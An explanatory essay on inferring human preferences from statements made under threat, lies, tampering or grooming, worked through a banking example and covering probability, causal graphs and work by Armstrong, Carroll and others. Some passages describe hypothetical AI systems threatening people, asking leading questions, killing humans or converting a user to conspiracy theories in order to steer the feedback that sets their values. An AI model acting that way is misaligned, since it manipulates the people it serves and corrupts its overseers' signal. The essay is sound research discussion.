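# Inferring human values from statements made under pressure or manipulation

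## The causal model and the argument about it

Value learning aims to build AI systems that infer people's preferences from evidence, so that programmers don't have to list every goal in advance. Much of this evidence consists of statements, which include anything people say, sign, click or rate. People usually mean their statements, but they also say things they don't mean when someone threatens or bribes them. In those cases, a system that takes every statement at face value will learn the wrong preferences.

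One proposed remedy treats a person's preference as a hidden cause of what they say. The learner (the system inferring the preference) can then also model other causes of the statement, and give the statement less weight when one of them may have produced it. A 2014 comment thread contains a short version of this proposal and the main objection to it. Both rely on a few ideas from probability and causal modelling that a single example can illustrate.

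### Ana's case

Suppose an AI assistant manages Ana's bank account and must learn whether she wants her savings transferred to an account a relative controls. The assistant asks her and she says "yes", but it has some reason to suspect that the relative threatened her beforehand. How much should her "yes" count?

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Ana's graph has three variables: whether she wants the transfer (preference), whether the relative threatened her (pressure), and whether she said "yes" or "no" (statement). Arrows run from preference to statement and from pressure to statement, because wanting the transfer and being threatened each make a "yes" more likely. No arrow runs from statement to preference, because saying "yes" does not make Ana want the transfer. The graph also has no arrow between preference and pressure, which is a simplification because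 relatives seldom threaten people who already agree.

The arrows don't specify probabilities, so each variable also needs a rule that gives its probability based on its direct causes. Preference and pressure have no causes in this graph, so each gets a prior probability. The statement has two causes, so its rule gives the probability of a "yes" in each of four cases, depending on whether Ana wants the transfer and whether she faces a threat.

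Those four entries are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true, and the order matters. P(yes | wants) describes how Ana talks when she wants a transfer. P(wants | yes) is what the assistant needs to know. Bayes' rule converts the one into the other, and it is easiest to read in the form of odds:

P(wants | yes) / P(does not want | yes) = [P(wants) / P(does not want)] × [P(yes | wants) / P(yes | does not want)]

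The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement is if Ana has the preference than if she does not. Suppose that Ana, when she is not under pressure, answers "yes" nine times in ten if she wants a transfer and one time in ten if she does not, perhaps because she misheard the question. The likelihood ratio is 9, and an assistant that began at even odds ends at nine to one, or 90 percent. If she would say "yes" equally often either way, the ratio is 1 and her answer is no evidence. A threat moves the ratio towards 1, because frightened people tend to agree regardless of what they want. The size of the change depends on the entries in the table.

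### Interventions and screening off

An intervention is an influence from outside the graph, and it can be hard or soft. A hard intervention fixes a variable's value and so removes the effect of its usual causes. If the relative takes Ana's phone and types "yes" himself, her preference has no effect on the message, so the graph for that occasion has no arrow from preference to statement. A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes without removing their effect. An ordinary threat is a soft intervention because Ana still gives the answer herself, and her preference still has some effect on it. She agrees at once if she liked the idea anyway, but may stall or refuse if she hates it.

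Screening off is a relation between pieces of information. A screens off B from C when, once A is known, learning B tells nothing more about C. Imagine that a bank clerk hears Ana's "yes" and writes it in a note. An assistant that heard Ana directly learns nothing further about her preference from the note, so her statement screens off the note from her preference. The seized phone gives the case that matters here. Once the assistant knows that the relative typed the message, the message adds nothing:

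P(wants | "yes", relative typed it) = P(wants | relative typed it)

If a threat replaces the typing, the equation generally fails. It holds only if the threat is so severe that Ana would be equally likely to say "yes" whatever she wanted.

Pressure "screens off" a statement from the person's preferences only if, under that pressure, the statement is equally likely whatever the person prefers. This can't be read from the graph alone, which has arrows from both preference and pressure to the statement. When the assistant learns that a threat occurred, it uses the entries for that threat in the statement's probability table, and those entries may still differ by preference. The screening-off claim is exact for the seized phone and the overwhelming threat, and an approximation for anything milder.

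### An early version

The idea of treating instructions as evidence with a causal history goes back at least to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which describes programmers' statements as sensory data caused by the programmers' knowledge. In its worked example, the AI starts out 90 percent sure that an action is "Friendly" (roughly, good for people). Programmers call an action Friendly 80 percent of the time when it is and 1 percent of the time when it isn't. That gives a likelihood ratio of 80, so their approval raises the AI's confidence to 99.86 percent.

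Yudkowsky also saw that statements with a common cause can all be wrong for the same reason. If a programmer gives several warnings out of nervousness, and the AI has independent reason to think the nervousness is misplaced, it should discount all of them, however strongly worded. Reassurance is also weak evidence, because untrustworthy programmers may claim to be trustworthy too. If Ana adds "nobody is forcing me", the assistant learns little, since a relative who can extract a "yes" can probably extract that sentence as well.

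### The exchange of 2014

In *Proper value learning through indifference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong (2014) warned that an AI system that updates its values on feedback from trusted humans has a motive to steer that feedback towards the values it already holds. A very powerful system could threaten people until they gave the moral answer it wanted. A weaker one could ask leading questions, or just choose the order in which it processed the evidence. Armstrong's remedy was an agent indifferent to changes in its own values, and he returned to this design in *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015).

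One commenter, called the Bayesian here, doubted that the causal model was needed. An AI could instead form beliefs about what is valuable by assigning probabilities to many candidate utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how good they are), and choose actions by their probability-weighted average score. Such an agent would gain nothing by distorting the evidence, because that wouldn't change what is valuable, just as controlling the news doesn't change physical facts.

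Armstrong replied that the result depends on the rule that links evidence to values. If the rule is "X is bad if and only if a human says it is bad", an AI can avoid ever having to conclude that X is bad by killing every human. Ana's assistant would have a milder version of the same defect if "Ana wants the transfer" meant "Ana says yes", because it could make the statement true by threatening her. Armstrong wanted X to count as bad if humans would have said so "freely, unpressured and unmanipulated", but he immediately added that someone would then have to define those words.

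The Bayesian's answer, written under Armstrong's post, was to build a causal model in which not wanting X causes people to call X bad. In such a model, the Bayesian wrote, pressure or manipulation will "screen off the inference from human utterances to human preferences". The Bayesian held that even a rudimentary model would be enough, and that people could already build one.

The causal model improves on the rule that Armstrong attacked, under which a statement settles what is bad. In the causal model, a statement is evidence of what people want, and that evidence is weaker when something else is known to have caused the statement. If the model includes the effect of threats, an assistant using it has no reason to treat a "yes" that it extracted from Ana by threats as evidence that she wants what she agreed to. Nobody has to define "freely" in the assistant's goals, because applying Bayes'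 rule already gives less weight to coerced statements.

A second commenter, the sceptic, found the word "rudimentary" surprising, because a model that can tell how much pressure and manipulation a situation contains is already elaborate. The sceptic agreed that a system will not readily infer preferences from an utterance if it recognises that an influence is acting on the utterance. But the sceptic argued that "deciding where an intervention is intervening in the graph may be difficult", especially when the model describes a person's mind.

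Screening off fits a threat much better than it fits a lie, although the Bayesian put pressure and manipulation in one phrase. Suppose Ana's relative doesn't threaten her but falsely tells her that her bank is about to fail. She believes him, comes to want the transfer, and sincerely says "yes". The lie changed her preference by changing her beliefs, and it left the arrow from preference to statement intact. An assistant that treats the "yes" as words put in her mouth is therefore wrong about what she now wants, but one that accepts it moves her savings because of a lie. An outside observer may see the same thing whether the relative threatened her or lied to her, a private conversation followed by a "yes".

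Another problem is that someone has to choose the model's variables. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* illustrates this with cholesterol. In its example, some studies that changed people's diets to change their cholesterol report more heart disease at high cholesterol, while others report the opposite. Replacing "cholesterol" with its two components, LDL and HDL, resolves the conflict because they push the risk in opposite directions. Raising total cholesterol is an ambiguous intervention because it doesn't specify which component changes.

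Ana's "preference" may be a bundle of the same sort. She may want her relative to have the money, and separately want the quarrel with him to end. A threat could greatly strengthen the second wish without changing the first. Whether it changed her preference or only her statement is unclear until the modeller decides which wish the variable stands for.

The Bayesian conceded that nobody could yet build models that made these inferences reliably, but thought a model with the same architecture would probably do so once it had been improved enough to predict people well. The Bayesian also agreed with Armstrong that the hard part is pointing to the right part of the model, but thought one could do this without defining "freely, unpressured and unmanipulated", because describing any one pressure-free environment would be enough.

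### What remains to test

The dispute resumed in *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, a later thread about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot learns what a human wants while acting on the human's behalf. One participant again argued for a model in which hidden preferences influence what people say. The other offered a test case in which someone is asked at gunpoint to report being perfectly happy. A sensible model implies that the person is lying, while one that assumes people are always rational implies that people really like being threatened in this way. Both models use Bayes' rule to infer hidden preferences from behaviour, but they make different assumptions about how people behave when threatened with a gun. The defender of the causal approach granted that specifying how observations relate to preferences is very difficult,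 but added that researchers on inverse reinforcement learning do expect to build good enough models.

The most secure claim follows from arithmetic. If the assistant's graph includes the threat, and its table has the correct probabilities for Ana's answers with and without one, then Bayes' rule gives her "yes" the right weight. The term "screen off" is too strong for mild threats, though, because her "yes" is still some evidence of what she values.

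The claim that a better model of the same design would find where an influence enters is much weaker. It assumes that a model that predicts accurately will also attribute influence correctly. Yet two models could predict Ana's "yes" equally well, even if in one the relative influenced what she said and in the other the relative influenced what she wanted. The 2014 thread contains no argument that better prediction would distinguish them.

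The claim about the pressure-free environment is attractive because it is easier to give one clear example of free speech than to draw a boundary between free and unfree speech. For Ana, the example might be a private room where the relative is absent and could never learn her answer, and the assistant would work out what she would say there. This deals with the threat fairly well, provided that the assistant's model predicts her answer correctly and Ana would believe the room was private. It helps less with the false story about the failing bank, because she would still believe it in the room.

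## How pressure weakens a statement as evidence

Under Bayes' rule, a "yes" is weaker evidence if a threat could have produced it. How much weaker depends on how Ana responds to threats, which we can calculate using a simple model of how she answers. The model also implies that a "no" she gives despite a threat can be far stronger evidence than one she gives freely.

### A threat in numbers

Let *a* be the pull of Ana's preference on her answer, towards "yes" if she wants the transfer and equally strongly towards "no" if she doesn't. Let T be the penalty she expects for refusing, on the same scale. Her answers then follow the logistic function, s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at x = 0:

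P(yes | wants) = s(a + T)

P(yes | does not want) = s(T − a)

This is a common model of noisy choice. The considerations for and against saying "yes" add up, and the more the total favours "yes", the more likely Ana is to say it. Only the difference between the consequences of the two answers matters, so T could equally be a bribe for agreeing.

Suppose the assistant begins with a probability of 0.30 that Ana wants the transfer. If nobody threatens her, she says "yes" 95 percent of the time if she wants it and 5 percent of the time if she doesn't. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 19, which raises the odds that she wants the transfer from 0.43 to about 8.1, or a probability of about 0.89.

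Now let T = 6, a penalty twice as strong as her preference. If she wants the transfer, she almost always says "yes". If she doesn't, she says it with probability s(3), or 95 percent, the same probability that she would agree without pressure to a transfer she wanted. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9999 / 0.9526, or 1.05, and the probability that she wants the transfer rises only from 0.30 to 0.31.

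| T | P(yes, wants) | P(yes, does not want) | Ratio of "yes", in favour | P(wants) after "yes" | Ratio of "no", against | P(wants) after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 20 | 0.90 | 20 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 8.2 | 0.78 | 49 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 2.0 | 0.46 | 202 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 0.9999 | 0.953 | 1.05 | 0.31 | 384 | 0.001 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.999 | 1.001 | 0.30 | 403 | 0.001 |

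The likelihood ratio of "yes" for any T is

s(T + a) / s(T − a) = (1 + e^(a − T)) / (1 + e^(−a − T))

Both exponentials shrink towards zero as T grows, so the ratio tends to 1 without ever reaching it.

Most of this does not depend on the logistic function. No probability exceeds 1, so the likelihood ratio of "yes" can't be larger than 1 / P(yes | does not want). If a threat gets a "yes" from 95 percent of unwilling people, the ratio is at most about 1.05. The assistant can calculate this limit from the rate at which unwilling people give in, without knowing how willing people behave.

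### Refusing under threat

The last two columns of the table show the opposite effect for "no". When Ana is free, a "no" counts about 20 to 1 against her wanting the transfer. At T = 6 it counts nearly 400 to 1. If she wanted the transfer, refusing would go against both her own wish and the threat, and in the model she would do so only about 1 time in 8,000. If she didn't want it, she would still refuse about 1 time in 21. So nearly every refusal under threat comes from someone who is unwilling.

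A threat strengthens "no" as evidence by the same factor that it weakens "yes". The likelihood ratio of "yes" in favour of the preference, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of "no" against it, is e^(2a) at every level of T, or about 403 here. A refusal can never count for more than about 403 to 1 against the preference.

Threats are still a poor way to find out what people want, because a refusal under threat is strong evidence but rare. Ana refuses in 68 percent of free conversations but in only 3 percent of those at T = 6. Averaged over both answers, her reply provides about 0.63 bits of information about her preference when she is free and about 0.02 bits under the threat.

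The extra strength of a refusal under threat is less secure than the weakness of a "yes", because it depends on the form of the model. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013) analyses a "noisy-OR" model, in which each cause has its own separate chance of producing the effect. In Ana's case, her wish and the threat could each independently produce a "yes", and a "no" means that both failed. The paper shows that when the effect is absent, learning about one cause gives no information about the other. If the chances match Ana's free answers and her 95 percent rate of giving in, a "yes" under threat is again worth about 1.05 to 1, but a "no" stays at 20 to 1.

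The noisy-OR model suits a threat that either frightens Ana completely or has no effect on her, while the logistic model suits a threat that she weighs against her wishes. Neither covers a person who wants the transfer but refuses because she resents the threat, and whose "no" would therefore be misleading about what she wants. An assistant can safely treat compliance under a severe threat as weak evidence, but it needs to know something about how Ana reacts to threats before treating defiance as overwhelming evidence.

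### Suspecting a threat

Usually the assistant won't know whether anyone threatened Ana. Suppose it puts the chance at 10 percent, with T = 6 if there was a threat, and suppose the chance is the same whatever she wants. The assistant then averages the two sets of probabilities:

P(yes | wants) = 0.9 × 0.953 + 0.1 × 0.9999 = 0.957

P(yes | does not want) = 0.9 × 0.047 + 0.1 × 0.953 = 0.138

The likelihood ratio is 6.9, so her "yes" raises the probability that she wants the transfer to about 0.75. A one-in-ten suspicion of a threat weakens her "yes" this much because Ana rarely agrees when she is unwilling and free to refuse. Threats account for more than two-thirds of the probability that she says "yes" when unwilling (0.095 out of 0.138).

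Her "yes" also raises the probability of a threat from 0.10 to about 0.25. The probability that she wants the transfer then falls from 0.75 to 0.31 if the assistant confirms the threat, or rises to 0.90 if the assistant rules it out.

In this pattern, known as explaining away, confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to invoke the others (Wellman and Henrion, 1993, *Explaining 'explaining away'*). *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) gives an everyday example. Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, either because he is catching a cold or because he is allergic to a cat. He sees small paw-prints on the furniture, which make a cat more likely and a cold less likely. Then he hears a small dog barking next door, which accounts for the paw-prints, so a cold becomes more likely again.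 The assistant's estimates would shift the same way if it found a string of missed calls from Ana's relative and then learned they were about a birthday.

Explaining away also lets the assistant use Ana's preference to infer whether she was threatened. If it learns from another source that she doesn't want the transfer, her "yes" raises the probability of a threat to 0.69. If it learns that she does want it, the probability returns to about 0.10. A learner that already knows a person's preferences fairly well can therefore use that person's statements to detect pressure.

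Merely suspecting a threat adds almost nothing to the weight of a refusal as evidence. People under threat rarely refuse, so a "no" lowers the probability of a threat from 0.10 to about 0.005, and the refusal counts about 20 to 1, as it would if made freely. The assistant can use the figure of nearly 400 to 1 for a refusal under threat only if it has separate evidence of the threat.

Explaining away is common, but two causes with a shared effect don't always compete. Druzdzel and Henrion state the condition with a quantity called product synergy. For Ana's "yes", the synergy is negative when

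P(yes | wants, threat) × P(yes | does not want, no threat) < P(yes | wants, no threat) × P(yes | does not want, threat)

Her numbers give 0.05 on the left and 0.91 on the right. The inequality holds exactly when a "yes" has a smaller likelihood ratio with the threat than without it. Druzdzel and Henrion prove that, for causes that are independent beforehand, learning of one cause lowers the probability of the other or leaves it unchanged if and only if the inequality holds in a weak form that allows the two sides to be equal.

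Pressure can also make a statement stronger evidence. Suppose Ana is usually too shy to agree to anything about money unless someone urges her. She says "yes" 90 percent of the time if she wants the transfer and has been urged, and 10 percent of the time in every other case. Without urging, her "yes" is no evidence that she wants the transfer, because she is equally likely to say it if she doesn't. With urging, the likelihood ratio is 9. An assistant that automatically discounted her answer because someone had urged her would be discounting it in the only case where it is informative.

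The result also requires preference and pressure to be independent beforehand, an assumption made in Ana's graph only for simplicity. Suppose Ana's relative threatens her with probability 0.13 if she doesn't want the transfer and 0.03 if she does, which keeps the overall chance of a threat at 10 percent. The threat itself is now evidence that she doesn't want the transfer. An assistant that hears her "yes" and confirms that the threat was made should lower its probability that she wants the transfer from 0.30 to about 0.09.

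### What "screens off" can mean

Confirming the threat greatly weakens the inference from what people say to what they prefer, but doesn't eliminate it. At T = 3, a "yes" still doubles the odds. This is explaining away, which is weaker than the screening off that the Bayesian in the 2014 thread claimed.

The literal claim requires context-specific independence, as Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013) call it in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*. Two variables are independent in a context if learning one gives no information about the other once a third variable takes a particular value. *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen, 2020) uses the example of an antibiotic. A larger dose normally leaves fewer bacteria, but the dose makes no difference if the bacteria carry a mutation that makes them resistant.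 Similarly, Ana's preference makes a difference to her answer when she is free, but it would make none under a threat that nobody could refuse.

In the logistic model this never quite happens, because s(T + a) is larger than s(T − a) for every finite T. By T = 10 the two differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the assistant can ignore the difference when it considers a single answer.

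A hard intervention, such as the relative typing "yes" on Ana's phone, instead removes the arrow from her preference to the message. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, compares observing a barometer's reading with setting the barometer to that reading by hand. Only the observation is evidence about a coming storm. He represents the interference as an extra cause of the variable, which is "idle" when nobody interferes and "do(x)" when someone forces the variable to x. Under "idle", the ordinary probability table applies. Under "do(yes)", the probability of a "yes" on Ana's phone is 1 whatever she wants, which amounts to deleting the arrow.

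Pearl's setup also separates a statement's consequences from its causes. An intervention can affect only variables further down the arrows. The relative's typing may lead the bank to move the money, just as a sincere "yes" would, but it can't change what Ana wants.

A removed arrow is a special case of context-specific independence. Tikka and colleagues add an on-off intervention variable for each variable in the graph and mark that variable's ordinary incoming arrows as inactive when the intervention is on. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) also refers to "context specific independences that arise from interventions". But not every context-specific independence comes from a removed arrow, because an overwhelming threat can make Ana's answer uninformative even though she types it herself. So the 2014 claim requires only context-specific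 independence at the level of pressure Ana faced, and it can hold even if nobody takes over her phone.

The graph alone can't establish that independence. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a graph captures only the independencies that hold for every value of the variables involved, and that the others appear only in the probability tables. Ana's graph is the same in every version of her story, but with one table a threat weakens her "yes" as evidence of her preference, with another urging strengthens it, and with a third her "yes" provides no evidence. The graph implies only that the assistant should expect her preference and the pressure on her to become related once it hears her answer. It doesn't determine the direction or size of the effect.

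The Bayesian's broader argument still holds, because it needs only the right probabilities for statements made under pressure. But the difference between almost no evidence and no evidence matters to a learner with a lot of data. At T = 6, about 62 coerced "yes" answers provide as much evidence as one free "yes", if they come from people who share the same preference and answer independently.

### Many endorsements under one pressure

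People under the same pressure often fail to meet that last condition. Suppose the savings belong jointly to Ana and her sisters, who either all want the transfer or all don't. Each of them answers the assistant separately and says "yes". The assistant again starts with a 30 percent probability that they want the transfer and a 10 percent probability of threats. Their agreement quickly becomes convincing if the relative decides separately whether to threaten each of them, but not if he threatens either all of them or none.

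| Unanimous "yes" answers | Separate threats, T = 6 | One shared threat, T = 6 | One shared threat nobody can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 50 | above 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

Each entry is the probability that the sisters want the transfer. In the last column, ten "yes" answers leave the assistant no more confident than one, and fifty leave it much less confident. Even willing sisters say "no" 5 percent of the time when free, so fifty freely given answers would probably include a few refusals, and fifty without a refusal suggest a threat. In the column for a shared threat at T = 6, each "yes" is still weak evidence that the sisters want the transfer, and with enough of them the assistant's confidence starts to rise again.

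Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. Using error rates from experiments, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. They added a small chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time regardless of guilt. If 1 percent of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50 to 95 percent. If only one in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten provide less evidence than three. They connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that the court must acquit a defendant if all its judges find him guilty.

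Yudkowsky's nervous programmer, whose warnings all spring from one misplaced worry, is a case of the same kind, and researchers have now measured something similar in AI systems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge which of two responses is better. The shared influence here was a tendency to make the same mistakes, with no pressure involved. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry roughly as much independent information as

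n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges would. Ten open-weight judges with a correlation of 0.21 came to about 3.5. Three more accurate judges from three different companies had a correlation of 0.56 and came to about 1.4, so sources that look separate may still share most of their errors.

Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors are concentrated in one vulnerable group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions get worse. They tested a filter for this that counts only the supporters outside that group. The same approach suits the sisters' case. If the assistant can find one sister whom the relative had no way to reach, her "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 20, about the same as the combined ratio for fifty sisters who all say "yes" but may have faced one shared threat at T = 6.

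The sisters answered separately, but people often endorse things in public, where each can see what the others have said. *Moral Inversion* (Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk, 2026) models that situation. There are two competing accounts of who caused a harm, H and L, and one of them is true. People take turns endorsing one account, each after seeing all the earlier endorsements and receiving a private signal about the truth. Endorsing the true account gives a payoff of 1. Endorsing L gives an extra v, such as approval or professional advantage, whether or not L is true. Everyone knows v.

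These endorsements are evidence about a fact, while Ana's answer is evidence about her own preference. Gradwohl and colleagues also leave coercion out of their model. But a fine of v for endorsing H would lead to the same choices as a reward of v for endorsing L, so the same arithmetic applies to a known penalty of that kind.

A person in the model endorses H only if she thinks the odds in its favour are at least (1 + v) / (1 − v). A larger v raises that threshold, so some people whose evidence mildly favours H now endorse L. Endorsing L, the compliant answer, therefore becomes weaker evidence for L, while endorsing H, the defiant answer, becomes stronger evidence for H. The same was true for Ana, but this model doesn't use the logistic function.

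Once the public record favours L strongly enough, everyone endorses L, even those with the strongest private signal for H. Economists call this a cascade. Further endorsements are then as uninformative as the message typed on Ana's phone, because people would endorse L whatever they privately knew.

In the benchmark model, public belief settles exactly at the point where a cascade begins. Suppose H and L start equally likely and the strongest private signal multiplies the odds by 3. With no reward, a consensus on L is correct 75 percent of the time. With a reward of v = 1/4, it is correct 64 percent of the time, no matter how many people have joined it. The reward also doubles the chance that the group settles on L when H is true, from 25 to 50 percent.

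The benchmark holds when weak private evidence is more common than strong evidence. Otherwise, a larger reward can have the opposite effect. In the paper's example, each person has a test of the truth that is 90 percent accurate with probability 5/7 and 75 percent accurate otherwise. When the reward v is 3/7, the first person endorses L only if her test favoured L, so her endorsement is enough to start a cascade immediately. When v is 7/13, she would also endorse L after a 75-percent-accurate test that favoured H. Her endorsement is therefore weaker evidence, so the next person still considers their own test, and the group needs more evidence before it settles on L. As a result, the group falsely agrees on L less often, and its agreement on L is more reliable.

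Gradwohl and colleagues prove that a large enough increase in the reward always removes this exception and restores the benchmark result. In the same example, a rise from 3/7 to 3/4 is enough. A learner therefore can't judge how much evidence a public consensus provides from the size of the reward and the number of endorsements alone. It also needs to know how good people's private evidence was and whether they were still using it when they spoke.

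## Where an influence can enter

In every calculation so far, pressure changed what Ana said but not what she wanted. Other influences change what she believes, what she wants, or what reaches the assistant after she has spoken. The sceptic in the 2014 thread thought it would be hard to decide where in the graph an influence acts. The location matters because each entry point leaves the assistant with different evidence.

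The graph now needs five variables. Ana's earlier preference helps cause her present preference. Her present preference and her beliefs cause her statement, and her statement causes the record the assistant reads, such as a text message. "Preference" here means something Ana wants for its own sake, such as her relative having the money or her savings being safe. Whether she wants the transfer depends on those preferences and on what she believes the transfer would do.

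The probability of any complete story is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(earlier) × P(present | earlier) × P(belief) × P(statement | present, belief) × P(record | statement)

An influence with a single entry point changes only one factor. We assume for now that the assistant knows which factor changed. Whether it could discover this from data is a separate problem.

### The record and the act of speaking

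If the relative types "yes" on Ana's phone, the record is no evidence of what she wants, so the probability that she wants the transfer stays at 0.30.

Answers still provide some evidence when only some are tampered with. Suppose the relative intercepts half of Ana's refusals and changes them to "yes". A recorded "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which raises the probability that she wants the transfer from 0.30 to 0.44. A recorded "no" still counts 20 to 1 against it, because he never changes a "yes" to a "no". But it isn't stronger evidence than that, as a refusal under threat would be, because Ana needs no courage to send a message that the relative happens to miss.

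Tampering leaves Ana's real answer intact, so the assistant can recover it by asking her through another channel. A threat acts one step earlier, on how she puts her preference into words, so her "yes" is weak evidence of what she wants, and there may be no honest answer to recover. Neither changes her preference, and in both cases the assistant should rely on whatever else it knows about her.

### A false belief

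The relative's false story about the failing bank affects Ana's beliefs. Suppose the assistant knows that he told it and that she believed him. Ana has two possible reasons to agree to the transfer: she may want her relative to have the money, or she may care strongly about keeping her savings safe. The assistant treats these reasons as independent and gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60, respectively. Ana says "yes" about 95 percent of the time if at least one reason applies and 5 percent of the time otherwise.

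Without the false story, a concern for safety would give her no reason to agree. Her "yes" would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.90 that she wants her relative to have the money, and the probability that she cares about safety would stay at 0.60. After the story, the same "yes" raises the probability that she wants her relative to have the money only to 0.41, but raises the probability that she cares about safety to 0.82. The lie makes her answer much weaker evidence that she wants her relative to have the money, and makes it evidence that she cares about safety.

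The assistant should therefore keep what it has learned about Ana's values and reject the transfer. It works out what would serve her by combining her preferences with its own information about the bank. The bank is sound, so her money would be less safe in an account that someone else controls. The only other reason for the transfer would be that she wants her relative to have the money, and she probably doesn't. An assistant that treated her "yes" as coerced would also refuse, but it would ignore evidence that could help it when she next chooses between two investments.

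This reasoning depends on the assistant being right about the bank as well as about Ana. A true warning would enter the graph at the same point and could have the same effect on Ana's answer, but her request would then be sensible. If the assistant dismissed every belief it didn't share, it would overrule people who knew more than it did.

### A changed preference

The relative might instead spend months grooming Ana, flattering her and cutting her off from her friends, until she sincerely wants him to have the money. Her "yes" is then honest, and she doesn't have to believe anything false about the transfer. The grooming changed the factor P(present | earlier).

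Let *a* be the pull of her earlier preference and G the strength of the grooming:

P(wants now | wanted before) = s(a + G)

P(wants now | did not want before) = s(G − a)

These are the equations for the threat applied one step up the graph, with "wants now" in place of "says yes" and G in place of T. At G = 6, with *a* = 3 as before, Ana's wanting the transfer now favours her having wanted it earlier by only 1.05 to 1.

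Once her present preference is known, her statement adds no evidence about her earlier preference, so it can't be better evidence about the past than her present preference is. Her "yes" raises the probability that she wanted the transfer before the grooming from 0.30 to 0.31, as with the threat, but it makes the assistant more than 99 percent sure that she wants the transfer now.

The parallel is less close for refusals. A "no" after the grooming is evidence of only about 1.9 to 1 against Ana having wanted the transfer earlier, compared with nearly 400 to 1 for a "no" under the threat. In the model, Ana gives the wrong answer about 5 percent of the time, which is about as likely as her having resisted the grooming. If her mistakes are independent, the assistant can remove most of this noise by asking her again on other days.

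The table gives the assistant's probabilities after one recorded "yes" in each case.

| Influence | Entry point | Ana wants the transfer now | She would want it without the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Forged message | Record | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Threat, T = 6 | Statement | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| False story about the bank | Belief | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Grooming, G = 6 | Present preference | above 0.99 | 0.31 |

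The last two columns agree for the forged message and the threat, so the assistant doesn't have to choose between them. They differ for the false story, but Ana's own aims determine which one to use. If safety was her reason for agreeing, she would withdraw her request once she learned the truth about the bank.

Grooming has no such test. The assistant could explain to Ana exactly what her relative did, and she might still want him to have the money. More data would make both estimates more accurate, but choosing which one the assistant should act on requires a normative assumption that can't come from observation.

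### Which preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a formal version. Most models of AI decision-making use one fixed reward function to score each step of what happens. In theirs, a person has a "cognitive state", θ, which can change from step to step, partly because of what the AI does. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and a course of action has the total score

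R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + R_θ(step 3) + …

Someone has to decide which θ to use in each term. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and conclude that each either risks influence people would object to or makes the AI impractically cautious. They assume the AI already knows every reward function and how it changes, so better inference would not solve the problem. Their θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so the false story and the grooming would both change θ. Ana's graph separates the two, and the grooming is the harder case.

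If the assistant follows Ana's earlier preferences, her relative gains nothing by grooming her. But the rule also blocks changes of mind that she would be right to make. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may go on encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They call this "reward lock-in".

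Earlier preferences can also commit people to lives they turn out to dislike. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Ana's assistant would also have to decide how far back to look for her preferences. If her relative has been influencing her since childhood, she may have no earlier preference that he didn't affect.

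Following Ana's present preferences avoids lock-in and lets her run her own life, but it also rewards anyone who changes what she wants. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, converting him is the best policy over three or more steps. If it scores every step by his final preferences, converting him is best even over a single step, because his original objection no longer counts.

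The assistant could instead ask what Ana would want now if her relative had never groomed her (the last column of the table). Carroll and colleagues examine a similar rule, which uses the preferences a person would have developed without the AI. Such a rule allows for ordinary changes of mind, but it discards any improvement the influence caused.

Suppose Ana's relative is an estranged brother who, instead of grooming her, spent those months becoming close to her again. She now wants to help him. Every number in the grooming row could be the same, yet few people would hold her to what she wanted during the estrangement. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. They conclude that the formal structure alone may not identify the right answer.

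People's preferences about how their own preferences change could distinguish the two stories. Ana may always have hoped to make peace with her brother, and she may have been horrified by the idea of anyone isolating her until she gave them money. An assistant that knew this could accept the change in one story and reject it in the other, without a general theory of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues' reward functions can't express such preferences directly, because they don't score changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it may be useful to extend them to cover those changes.

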